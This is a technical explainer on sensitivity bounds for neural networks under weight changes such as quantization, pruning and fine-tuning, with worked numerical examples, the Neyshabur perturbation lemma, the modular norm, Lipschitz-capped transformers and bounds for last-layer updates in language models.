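# Bounds on how far a neural network's output can move when its weights change

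## Weights, outputs and what a sensitivity bound says

A sensitivity bound is a proved limit on how much a neural network's output can change when its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, change by no more than a stated amount. Engineers often change the weights of finished networks. They round weights to fewer digits (quantization) or set many of them to zero (pruning) so that the network runs on cheaper hardware, and they train networks further on new data, in some uses continually. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models at the manufacturer Bosch that had to learn 25 product configurations over five years without getting worse at the earlier ones still in operation. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, also mention attackers who change weights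 by flipping bits in the memory that holds them.

In all these cases, the question is whether the changed network still behaves like the old one. Testing shows this for the updates and inputs tested, while a bound also covers untested ones within its stated range.

### Networks, weights and updates

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers to produce another list. Each unit in a layer (a neuron) multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function, the activation, to the total. One popular activation, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The results become the input of the next layer. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write the network as Φ(x, w), a function of the input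 x and the weights w. Sensitivity bounds hold x fixed and vary w, whereas much of the research on robustness does the reverse.

A classifier is a network that picks one of several answers. Its last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest logit. A language model does the same, choosing among the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

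Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss on example data. The loss is a number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data, starting from the trained weights. A weight perturbation is the difference between the new weights and the old after any change, whatever its cause. It is written ΔW for one layer and Δθ for all the weights together.

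### Measuring a change

A small example network has two inputs, two possible answers and a single layer with no bias or activation. Its weight matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0.5). For the input x = (3, 4), the logits are 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 and 1·3 + 0.5·4 = 5, so the network outputs the first answer. The margin is the gap between that answer's logit and the next highest, here 5.

Suppose an update adds 0.3 to the top-left weight and 0.4 to the bottom-right one. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is 0.4. Some authors use the largest absolute entry instead, which is also 0.4 here. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, but it can be far smaller. An update that adds 0.01 to each of ten thousand diagonal weights has a Frobenius norm of 1 and a spectral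 norm of 0.01. A limit on weight change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses.

The update moves the tiny network's logits to 10.9 and 6.6. The change in the logit vector has length 1.84, and the margin between the two logits drops from 5 to 4.3.

For language models, people more often compare probabilities, usually by the KL divergence: the average, weighted by the old model's probabilities, of the logarithm of old probability over new. If the old model gives two tokens probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the new one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092. A shift half as large, to 0.7 and 0.3, yields only 0.026. As Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, explains, for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the margin moves in proportion to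 it. (The Fisher information matrix holds the coefficients of that squared growth for changes in the weights.)

An answer can therefore change even when the KL divergence is small. A shift from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 changes the top token with a KL divergence of only about 0.0008. This is less than a hundredth of the divergence in the first example, where the top token stays the same. Accuracy can also hide changed answers, because those that become wrong may offset those that become right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts both kinds of change as *flips*.

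### Proving that an answer cannot flip

Suppose that all anyone knows about an update to the tiny network is that its Frobenius norm is at most 0.5. The logits change by ΔW times x, and the length of that vector is at most the norm of ΔW times the length of x, which is √(9 + 16) = 5. So the logits move by at most 2.5. The margin suffers most when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount d. That costs 2d of margin, and the change in the logits then has length √2·d, so the margin can lose at most √2 times the length of the logit change:

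margin loss ≤ √2 × ‖x‖ × ‖ΔW‖ = √2 × 5 × 0.5 ≈ 3.54

The margin was 5, so the answer cannot flip, whichever weights the update changes. With more than two answers, the same argument applies to each competing answer.

Solving the formula for the update size shows that the guarantee holds for updates smaller than 5/(√2 × 5) ≈ 0.707. One update of exactly that size erases the margin. It subtracts 0.1·x from the first row and adds it to the second, so the rows become (1.7, 0.6) and (1.3, 0.9) and both logits equal 7.5.

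Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove the general version, which covers any architecture and changes in several layers at once. They replace ‖x‖ with the network's Lipschitz constant in the weights, which is the largest ratio of output change to weight change over a stated set of weights, with the input held fixed. For a single linear layer, that constant is the length of the layer's input, so the bound reduces to the calculation above. Tsai and colleagues instead measure the update by its largest entry. If no last-layer weight moves by more than ε, they show that the margin falls by at most 2ε times the sum of the layer's inputs. In the example this limit is 14ε, so a flip needs ε of at least 0.357.

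The one-layer network has a Lipschitz constant of 5 everywhere, but with a second layer, sensitivity to a weight change depends on the current weights. For example, a network with one weight u in its first layer and one weight v in its second has output v·u·x, which is 6 when x = 1, u = 2 and v = 3. The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, is then (3, 2), so a small rise in u raises the output by three times as much, and a small rise in v by twice as much. If both weights rise by 0.1, the Jacobian predicts a change of 0.5, and the true change is 2.1 × 3.1 − 6 = 0.51. If both rise by 1, it predicts a change of 5, and the true change is 6.

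The shortfall is the product of the two weight changes, so the Jacobian at the old weights is not enough to prove a bound for an update of nonzero size. A proof needs the largest Jacobian length among all the weights the update might reach. The length is √13 ≈ 3.61 at the old weights and reaches 4.61 within distance 1 of them. It has no upper limit over all possible weights, which is why the definition refers to a "stated set of weights".

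### A known update, a typical update and the worst update

"How sensitive is this network?" can mean three different things, and the answers can be far apart.

If you know both the update and the input, you can run the original and updated networks and compare their outputs directly, so you don't need a bound. The update of size 0.5 above reduced the tiny network's margin by 0.7.

A typical update of size 0.5, meaning one in a random direction, changes the tiny network's margin by about 1.77 (root mean square) and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The worst update of that size lowers the margin by 3.54, which is only twice as much because the network has just four weights. In a one-layer network with n weights, a random update typically changes the margin by about 1/√n as much as the worst update of the same size, or a thousandth as much with a million weights. Tests with random noise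 can therefore find no problem in a large network even though an update of the same size in another direction would be very harmful. A worst-case bound can also fail to cover updates that would almost certainly be harmless.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared all three on language models, with the sizes matched. Moving the weights in random directions left benchmark scores almost unchanged up to some distance. They established with 99% confidence that this holds for more than 90% of directions at a noise level of 0.01, for the model Qwen2.5-7B on a test of safe behaviour. When they searched for the worst direction, every capability they measured collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

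Real fine-tuning fell in between, at a point that depended on the data. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developers' own fine-tuned version looked much like a random one. Ten steps of training on a harmful data set gave a direction that quickly broke the safety behaviour and left mathematics and coding intact. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a loss, so there is no reason to expect its direction to be random, and finding no harm in noise tests is weak evidence that fine-tuning will cause none. A search can find a harmful update, but a failed search does not prove that none exists.

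Proving that none exists is hard because, when the weights can vary, the network multiplies unknowns by each other, as in the product v·u·x, instead of multiplying unknown inputs by known weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that this makes verification harder even for networks with no nonlinear activation function, for which efficient algorithms solve every previously studied verification problem. Once each weight may vary within a narrow interval, verifying these networks becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Methods that must scale to large networks therefore generally compute an upper bound on the worst case instead of its exact value.

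### One input, a data set, all inputs

The no-flip proof above concerned one input. For the input x = (−1, 3), the same network produces logits of 1 and 0.5. The margin is now 0.5 and the input has length 3.16, so the answer is guaranteed only for updates smaller than 0.11. An update of size 0.3 therefore provably preserves the first answer, but the bound doesn't settle whether it preserves the second. Repeating the calculation over a data set gives the share of its answers that provably survive an update of a given size. However large that share is, it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the data set.

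Some bounds hold for all inputs in a region. Petersen and Zech prove one for every input whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) defines stability more strictly, requiring every output to move by less than ε for every input, every starting point near some reference weights, and every update that stays under a size limit in each layer. Bounds that cover more cases are harder to compute. As *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) points out, a Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs requires a search over inputs and weights together.

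All these bounds limit how much the output changes. However small the update, it is usually impossible to guarantee that no answer flips on any input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary where two logits tie, and a slight shift of that boundary moves it past a few of them. A workable specification, which states precisely what behaviour to preserve and on which inputs, therefore has to exclude the near-ties or tolerate some changes there. Anyone writing a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe to use, has to make the same choice.

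### Sound, tight, loose and vacuous

A bound is sound if it is never wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the term for verifiers, which are programs that try to prove properties of networks. A sound verifier confirms only true properties, and a complete one confirms every true property. Sensitivity bounds are designed to be sound but are mostly incomplete. For example, many updates larger than 0.707 do not change the tiny network's answer, but the bound cannot confirm this for any of them.

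A computed bound can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. Evans and Tanner apply their result to trained networks using estimated Lipschitz constants, and if an estimate is too low, the resulting guarantee may be false. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changed depending on such details of the hardware and software, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the change.

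A bound is tight if the true worst case reaches it, as in the one-layer example. Mathematicians also use the word in a weaker sense, for a bound that at least one network reaches. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, prove that their bound is tight in this weaker sense, because for every architecture they cover, some pair of weight settings and some input give exact equality. This does not show how close the bound comes for a particular trained network.

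A loose bound is true but well above the change that actually occurs. Felicio proved a limit on the share of top tokens that can change, given how far the probabilities have moved. This limit starts from the change in the outputs, which is the quantity a sensitivity bound limits when the weights change. In tests on compressed and otherwise perturbed language models, no model exceeded the limit, and the typical model reached 16% of it. Because the tests used the kinds of updates people actually make, that figure reflects both slack in the proof and the mildness of ordinary compression. A loose bound can still be useful, since a limit six times the real change proves that an answer stands if its margin is ten times the real change.

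A bound with enough slack is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. The standard example is a guarantee that accuracy is at least zero. A guarantee that a margin of 5 will shrink by at most 10,000 is just as uninformative. Depth is a common cause, since bounds that multiply the layers' spectral norms grow exponentially with the number of layers, as *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) notes. The term "vacuous" is used mostly in generalization theory, the study of how well a network will do on data it has not seen. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), generalization bounds built from weight norms are generally vacuous for deep networks. Researchers have found non-vacuous bounds by other methods, but these often require changing the network first. For example, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without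 any modification* (2025) describes an earlier bound for the language model Llama 2 that applies to a copy with its weights rounded to two bits, not to the original.

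## Bounds from multiplying layer norms

The simplest way to bound a deep network's sensitivity is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. This requires little more than the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is quick to estimate. However, the resulting bound can be many orders of magnitude too large.

### The perturbation lemma

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved such a bound as a step towards a generalization bound. Their lemma covers networks with d layers, ReLU activations and no biases. Write W₁ to W_d for the weight matrices, ΔW₁ to ΔW_d for their changes, and ‖·‖ for the spectral norm of a matrix or the length of a vector. Suppose that the input has length at most B and that no layer changes by more than 1/d of its own spectral norm. Then

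‖output change‖ ≤ e × B × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) × (‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖ΔW_d‖/‖W_d‖)

where e ≈ 2.718. In words, the output moves by at most e times B, times the product of the norms, times the sum of the relative layer changes.

The proof follows the error upwards from the input. Take any layer with weights W. Let h be the vector that enters it in the old network and h′ the vector that enters it in the new one. The old layer computes Wh and the new one (W + ΔW)h′. The difference splits into two parts:

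(W + ΔW)h′ − Wh = (W + ΔW)(h′ − h) + ΔW h

The part with h′ − h is the error carried over from earlier layers, and the part with ΔW h is the error added by this layer's own change. The lemma then follows from five inequalities, each of which loosens the bound.

1. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the inherited and fresh errors simply add up. This is exact only if they point the same way. In a real network they can partly cancel.
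2. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm. The inherited error therefore grows by a factor of at most ‖W‖ + ‖ΔW‖, and the fresh error is at most ‖ΔW‖ × ‖h‖. Equality requires the vector to lie along the one direction that the matrix stretches most. For the whole product to be exact, the most-stretched direction of each layer has to come out aligned with that of the next.
3. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. It often reduces it, because a unit whose total is negative in both networks outputs zero in both, which erases any difference there.
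4. The length of h is at most B times the norms of all the earlier layers. This repeats the losses from stretching and from ReLU, now for the activations themselves. In return, the lemma holds for every input of length up to B.
5. Since ‖ΔW‖ is at most ‖W‖/d, each layer multiplies the inherited error by at most (1 + 1/d)‖W‖, and (1 + 1/d) to the power d is less than e. If the update is much smaller than the permitted 1/d, this wastes nearly a factor of e.

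The last loss is avoidable. Starting from zero error at the input and applying the first four inequalities layer by layer gives

‖output change‖ ≤ B × [(‖W₁‖ + ‖ΔW₁‖) × … × (‖W_d‖ + ‖ΔW_d‖) − ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖]

with no limit on the size of the update. For the two-weight network of the previous section (u = 2, v = 3), with both weights raised by 0.1, this gives 0.51, which is exactly the true change. The lemma gives 1.36. With one weight per layer and no ReLU there are no directions to misalign, so the factor of e accounts for almost all the slack.

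Misaligned directions loosen the bound far more in wide networks. A large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries, scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector, has a spectral norm of about 2. A stack of 32 such matrices leaves a typical vector's length roughly unchanged, but the product of their norms is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. ReLU widens the gap. It removes about half the squared length of a vector with balanced positive and negative entries, so ReLU networks usually start with random weights that are √2 times larger to compensate. Each matrix then has a spectral norm of about 2.83, and the product over 32 layers is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, even though typical activations keep their length.

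The fresh error is a partial exception. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds that the limit on ΔW h is fairly tight when ΔW is a gradient update and h is an input from that training step. Gradient descent builds its updates from the layer's inputs, so the two align. For fine-tuning, then, most of the slack probably comes from how the proof passes errors from layer to layer, and little from how it measures the update.

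### Thirty-two layers

Suppose a network has 32 layers of spectral norm 2, and an update changes each by 0.1%. That is well inside the permitted 1/32, or about 3.1%. The product of the norms is 4.3 × 10⁹ and the relative changes sum to 0.032, so the lemma gives

e × 4.3 × 10⁹ × 0.032 × B ≈ 3.7 × 10⁸ × B

Dropping the loose last inequality only lowers this to 1.4 × 10⁸ × B. For an input of length 1 and a margin of 5, the lemma guarantees that the answer stays the same only if each layer changes by less than about one part in 10¹¹. Rounding the weights from double to single precision typically changes them by more than that.

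The bound depends heavily on the layers' spectral norms. The same update gives a bound of 1.8 × B if every layer has a norm of 1.1, and 0.087 × B if every layer has a norm of 1. Neyshabur and colleagues note that the exponential growth with depth disappears when the norms are close to one.

Shrinking the weights lowers the bound but also shrinks the margins, so it does not by itself help certify answers. The output's length is at most B times the product of the norms, so the margin is at most √2 times that. The lemma limits the loss of margin to √2 times its bound on the output change. It can therefore certify an answer only if the relative changes sum to less than 1/e ≈ 0.37, or about 1.15% per layer when spread evenly over 32 layers. The limit is this high only for a network whose margin is as large as its norms allow. Trained networks fall far short of that margin if their layers stretch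 typical vectors much less than their norms permit.

### Change relative to the output

A change of 3.7 × 10⁸ × B is only 8.7% of the largest output that the same norms permit. The bound looks absurd because the actual output is far smaller than this maximum. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) therefore bounds the change as a fraction of the actual output.

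In the two-weight network, u rises by 5% and v by 3.3%, so the output rises by 1.05 × 1.033 − 1 ≈ 8.5%. For L layers with relative changes r₁ to r_L, now measured in the Frobenius norm, the corresponding expression is

(1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + r_L) − 1

With 32 layers and changes of 0.1%, this comes to just 3.25%. It is not yet a bound, however. The theorem that Bernstein and colleagues proved has another factor in front:

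‖output change‖ / ‖old output‖ ≤ (κ² × β/α)^L × [(1 + r₁) × … × (1 + r_L) − 1]

Here α and β are the smallest and largest factors by which the activation function can scale the length of a vector or the distance between two vectors. A matrix's condition number is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least, and κ is an upper limit on the condition numbers of all the old matrices, new matrices and updates. The bound depends on these quantities because it divides by the size of the actual output. Guaranteeing that the output is not tiny requires a limit on how much each layer can shrink a vector.

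The factor quickly raises the bound far above 3.25%. If the activation function does not increase the factor (β/α = 1) and κ is 1.1, the theorem allows the output of the 32-layer network to change by 14 times its own length. If κ is 2, it allows a change of 6 × 10¹⁷ times that length. The limit stays under 100% only if κ is below about 1.055. A "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, has β/α equal to one over the slope, so a slope of 0.1 alone contributes a factor of 10³² over 32 layers. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU, which can turn a nonzero vector into zero and would therefore make α zero.

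The condition on the updates is also strict. A low-rank update, which sends some nonzero vectors to zero, has an infinite condition number κ. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a little noise in the updates may often restore full rank in practice. κ is then finite, but it is still very large if the update is nearly low-rank.

To remove the factor, they set α and β to ½, which models ReLU as letting half of its inputs through. They also set κ to 1, which means that every matrix, including every update, stretches all directions equally. They call the result *deep relative trust* and apply it to the relative change in the gradient of the loss. They present it as a modelling assumption, and it also leaves out a term that depends on the choice of loss. The 3.25% therefore applies to an idealized network and is not guaranteed for a real one.

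Their experiments support the form of the formula. They trained plain layered networks of 2 and 16 layers to recognize handwritten digits, froze them at ten points during training, and moved every layer along its gradient by the same relative amount. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the relative change in gradient grew roughly exponentially with the size of the step. The growth was much milder in the 2-layer network. Since the test followed one direction at each point and recorded losses and gradients, it provides little evidence about how large the worst output change could be.

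The formula also proved useful for training, which, unlike certification, can rely on a rule that is only usually about right. Under deep relative trust, a step straight down the gradient of a 32-layer network lowers the loss as long as each layer changes by less than 2^(1/32) − 1, or about 2.2%. Bernstein and colleagues built an optimizer, Fromage, that changes every layer by a fixed fraction per step. It trained plain networks at least 50 layers deep, while standard optimizers failed beyond 25 layers. An initial setting of 1% per step worked on all four of their larger benchmarks.

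### Limits on single weights

Other bounds limit the largest change in any single weight, which suits quantization, where the rounding step sets that limit directly. Petersen and Zech's bound for inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1 is of this kind. Suppose a ReLU network has L hidden layers, at most n units in any layer (counting the input and output), and P weights and biases in all. If none of these exceeds M in absolute value before or after the update, where M is at least 1, and none changes by more than δ, then

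largest change in any output ≤ (2Mn)^L × P × δ

The proof turns the old network into the new one by changing one weight or bias at a time, which takes P steps. For each step, it bounds the activation that the weight multiplies and the effect of the resulting error on later layers. Both bounds assume the worst case, in which every weight has size M and all contributions add up. The proof then sums the resulting bounds over the P steps.

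This version includes biases and needs no matrix norms, but it is far looser. With 31 hidden layers of 1,000 units and M = 1, it multiplies δ by about 10¹¹⁰. It is loose partly because M must be at least 1, while most weights in wide networks are much smaller. Petersen and Zech use the result to show that a network's function varies continuously with its weights, for which any finite constant is enough. This continuity is part of a proof about the shape of the set of functions an architecture can represent.

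### Using observed activations

A bound for one particular input doesn't need to guess how large the activations could be. Running the old network on the input reveals them. Tsai and colleagues use this to bound the loss of margin when one hidden layer changes by at most ε in each weight. The limit is the product of four quantities:

- ε itself
- the sum of the absolute activations entering the changed layer
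- the largest row sum of absolute weights in each later hidden layer, multiplied together
- the sum of the absolute differences between the last-layer weights of the two competing answers

The earlier layers' norms do not appear, because the measured activations replace them.

Suppose the tiny network from the previous section, whose weight rows are (2, 1) and (1, 0.5), has an extra layer in front of it. This layer passes the input (3, 4) through unchanged and is followed by a ReLU. Its inputs sum to 7, and the differences between the two rows sum to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If only the extra layer changes, the margin can fall by at most 7 × 1.5 × ε = 10.5ε. Reducing every weight in that layer by ε lowers the margin by exactly this much, provided ε is small enough for the ReLU to stay active.

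Tsai and colleagues extend the single-layer result to updates that change every layer by treating each layer's effect as a separate error. The errors interact, since a change in one layer alters what the next layer receives. One sound way to combine them is to change the layers one at a time from last to first. Each change then acts on the original, measured activations, and only the weights above it have already changed. In the example with ε = 0.1, changing the last layer reduces the margin by at most 2 × 0.1 × 7 = 1.4. The differences between the last layer's rows may now sum to as much as 1.9, so changing the first layer reduces the margin by at most 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33. The total bound is 2.73, compared with a true worst case of 2.17. The bound is smaller than the margin of 5, so the network's answer does not change.

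Using measured activations helps less in a deep network. In the 32-layer example, each layer has spectral norm 2. If the measured activations have length B at every layer, replacing the earlier layers' norms with these measurements lowers the bound from 1.4 × 10⁸ × B to about 8.9 × 10⁶ × B. The bound still includes the later layers' norms, and the first layer accounts for half of the total because its error passes through 31 others. Freezing the early layers would remove the largest terms. The tighter bound also covers only inputs that have been run through the network.

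### The modular norm and attention

Large and colleagues extended the method from plain stacks of layers to modern networks, which also add branches together, rescale activations, and use attention, which passes information between tokens. They attached two quantities to every component. One is its sensitivity, a limit on how much it amplifies a small change in its input. The other is a norm for its weights, chosen so that a small weight change moves the component's output by no more than the norm of that change. They call a component *well-normed* if both limits hold.

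When one component feeds another, their sensitivities multiply, and the first component's weight norm is scaled up by the second's sensitivity. When two components process the same input side by side, their sensitivities add. Applying these rules through the whole network gives a single norm for all the weights, the *modular norm*, which is the largest of the suitably scaled layer norms. Large and colleagues prove that a network made of well-normed components is itself well-normed, so its Lipschitz constant in the weights, measured in the modular norm, is at most 1 wherever the conditions hold. The user also assigns each component a "mass", which sets the share of the total output change it may contribute.

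The scale factors still contain the layer-by-layer product, which stays at 1 only if every block has a sensitivity of 1. A linear layer, suitably rescaled for its width, satisfies the conditions as long as its spectral norm and the root-mean-square size of its inputs are both at most 1.

A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, giving x + block(x). Even if the block has a sensitivity of 1, this sum can double a change, so 32 such blocks can multiply it by 2³². Large and colleagues use a weighted average instead. With 32 blocks, each step computes (31/32)·x + (1/32)·block(x), whose sensitivity is 1. Even if each block had a sensitivity of 2, the total would be (1 + 1/32)³² ≈ 2.7. They also prove that limits on the second derivatives do not grow with depth in this design. These limits control how fast the Jacobian changes as the weights move, which helps extend results about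 tiny updates to updates of a definite size.

Attention requires limits on the activations as well. It computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* vector for each token, scores pairs of tokens by the dot product of query and key, and uses the softmax of the scores to average the values. Standard attention therefore multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its sensitivity can grow without limit as the input grows, and no Lipschitz bound holds for all inputs. Large and colleagues prove a sensitivity of 1 if every query, key and value has a root-mean-square size of at most 1. They also divide the scores by the vectors' dimension, whereas standard attention divides by its square root. For example, two perfectly aligned vectors with 64 entries and a root-mean-square size of 1 have a dot product of 64. The usual division by 8 gives a score of 8, and dividing by 64 gives 1. A further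 factor of ⅓ compensates for the same input feeding the queries, keys and values.

As Large and colleagues used it, the framework does not certify trained networks, because they choose starting weights that meet the conditions but do not enforce them during training. They also give ReLU a sensitivity of 1/√2, which fits vectors with balanced positive and negative entries, but the worst case is 1. Over 31 activations, that difference alone compounds to a factor of about 46,000. They mainly aimed to scale weight updates so that a learning rate tuned on a small network also suits a wider or deeper one, and this largely worked in their tests on image classifiers and small language models.

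### What a small bound costs

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) went further in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* and capped the weight norms throughout training. They trained transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models, with 145 million parameters on internet text. Their design uses the averaged residual connections and the rescaled attention, and drops layer normalization, which rescales activations during the computation. To compute a bound, they work out how large each layer's activations could be, then combine the layers' sensitivities. The table compares three of their models with an unconstrained baseline. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly on held-out text, and the last column gives the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

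| Cap on each layer's norm | Bound on sensitivity to inputs | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (baseline) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model that matched the baseline also trained on four times as much text. Its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful in practice. With a cap of 16, a block of two weight matrices can amplify a change by up to 16 × 16/1.1289 ≈ 227 (the divisor comes from the rescaled activation function), and averaging over the layers no longer keeps the total small. The bound for attention is even worse because it depends on limits on activation size that can grow from layer to layer.

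The observed activations suggest that the network operates far from this worst case. However, their largest value, 160, does not measure sensitivity to weight changes, so it cannot establish how loose the bound of 10²⁶⁴ is. Measuring that would require searching for the weight changes that move the output most.

The table also doesn't show that accurate language models have to be sensitive. A tight cap restricts both what a network can compute and what its owner can prove, and either may explain the drop to 21%. Tight caps reduced accuracy less on smaller tasks. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, with a lower loss than an existing baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers with the same accuracy of about 45% but bounds of 7,618.8 and 15.2. The one with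 the lower bound stayed more accurate when they altered the images to fool it. Training choices can evidently lower the bound a lot without hurting accuracy, at least in small networks.

A small constant is informative only when compared with a margin. Dividing all the largest model's logits by 10²⁶⁴ would give a bound of 1 without changing any answers, but it would shrink the margins by the same factor.

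These figures all concern changes to the input. The same product enters weight bounds because a change to one layer's weights first changes that layer's output, which is the input of everything above it. In the perturbation lemma, leaving aside the factor of e, the contribution of layer k is

B × (norms of the layers before k) × ‖ΔW_k‖ × (norms of the layers after k)

The last factor bounds how sensitive the rest of the network is to its input. For the first layer, it includes almost the whole product of layer norms. A weight bound computed the same way for the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound would therefore also be extremely large, and methods that lower the input bound generally lower the weight bound too.

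The size of the update is easier to control. Newhouse and colleagues trained their transformers with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate, provided that its internal approximation does not overshoot. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.001 then move each matrix by at most 0.1 in spectral norm, not counting any separate shrinking or capping of the weights. This limit on ‖ΔW‖ is known before training starts and holds for any data. But the bound on the output change is still too large to be useful if the limit is multiplied by a constant anywhere near 10²⁶⁴.

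## Bounds when only some layers may change

A product bound is loose mainly because it must account for the layers above and below the change. If every layer except the last is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed during the update, this looseness disappears for any input that someone has already run through the network.

### The last layer alone

The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector of features z, which the earlier layers compute, by a weight matrix W with one row per token. With the earlier layers frozen, z is the same before and after the update, so the bound for the tiny one-layer network applies with z in place of x:

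‖output change‖ = ‖ΔW z‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖z‖

For every update size, some update attains this bound. Similarly, each logit moves by at most the length of the change in its row times the length of z, and it moves exactly that far when the row's change points along z.

A gradient step on a single token changes every row by a multiple of z, so each logit at that position moves as far as the bound allows for its row.

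### A limit for every input

A bound that covers inputs nobody has run needs a limit on the length of z. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, note that nearly all widely used language models have a normalization layer just before the last linear layer. The common type, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries. The result has length √d, where d is the number of entries, or slightly less because of a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *Hista and Numca* (2026) proves that the final length is at most √d times the largest gain, whatever the input. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) derives a similar limit for the older layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias.

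One large gain can make this limit much larger. A tighter version multiplies each entry of a row's change by the corresponding gain, then multiplies the length of the resulting vector by √d. Both versions require the gains to stay frozen.

### One token and a whole reply

Suppose a model has 4,096 features and all gains equal 1, so z has length 64. If an update moves each row of the last layer by at most 0.01, every logit shifts by at most 0.01 × 64 = 0.64. A token's probability changes most if its own logit moves by 0.64 in one direction and all the others move by 0.64 in the other. That changes its odds by a factor of e^1.28 ≈ 3.6, so its probability changes by at most a factor of 3.6. The probability of a likely token can only fall by a smaller factor. For example, a probability of 0.9 stays at or above 0.71.

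Real gains can weaken the bound. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports final feature vectors of length about 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B. At these lengths, the same row changes would allow a factor of about 16 in Llama and 400 to 740 in Qwen.

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so over 100 tokens the log-probability may move by up to 100 × 1.28 = 128, which changes the probability by a factor of about 4 × 10⁵⁵. If the old model would write a harmful reply once in a trillion attempts, the bound does not rule out that the new model writes it every time. For the bound to keep every 100-token reply within a factor of e ≈ 2.7 of its old probability, no row could move by more than about 0.00008.

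The total is looser than the bound for one token because the same update applies at all 100 positions. If the feature vectors at those positions were at right angles to each other, an update that lowered a row's logit equally at every position could lower it by only 0.064 at each. Averaging over replies also gives a smaller bound than the worst case. The KL divergence per token is at most 0.64²/2 ≈ 0.2 (by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities). Over 100 tokens this adds up to about 20, which is still far too large to rule out a rare harmful reply.

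For a known prompt and reply, the old model's probabilities tighten the bound. If the old model gives each of the 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the reply can become at most about 10 billion times less likely. If each probability is 0.999, the limit is 1.3 times. If the model always picks the top token, the reply will stay exactly the same whenever each top token is more than 3.6 times as likely as the runner-up. The first token stays the same, so the features at the second position stay the same, which keeps the second token the same, and so on to the end.

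All of this fails for models that use one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute the logits, as GPT-2 does. Changing the last layer of such a model also changes its first, so z is no longer fixed. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving the output layer its own copy of the matrix before the update, which takes some extra memory.

### Moving the change to earlier layers

If an earlier layer changes, the bound has to include every layer above it. The plain network in the earlier example has 32 layers, each with spectral norm 2. Suppose the measured activations entering each layer have length 1 and the update changes each unfrozen layer by 0.1% of its norm. The table gives the resulting limit on the output change.

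| Layers that may change | Limit on output change |
|---|---|
| Last 1 | 0.002 |
| Last 4 | 0.030 |
| Last 8 | 0.51 |
| Last 16 | 133 |
| All 32 | 8.9 million |

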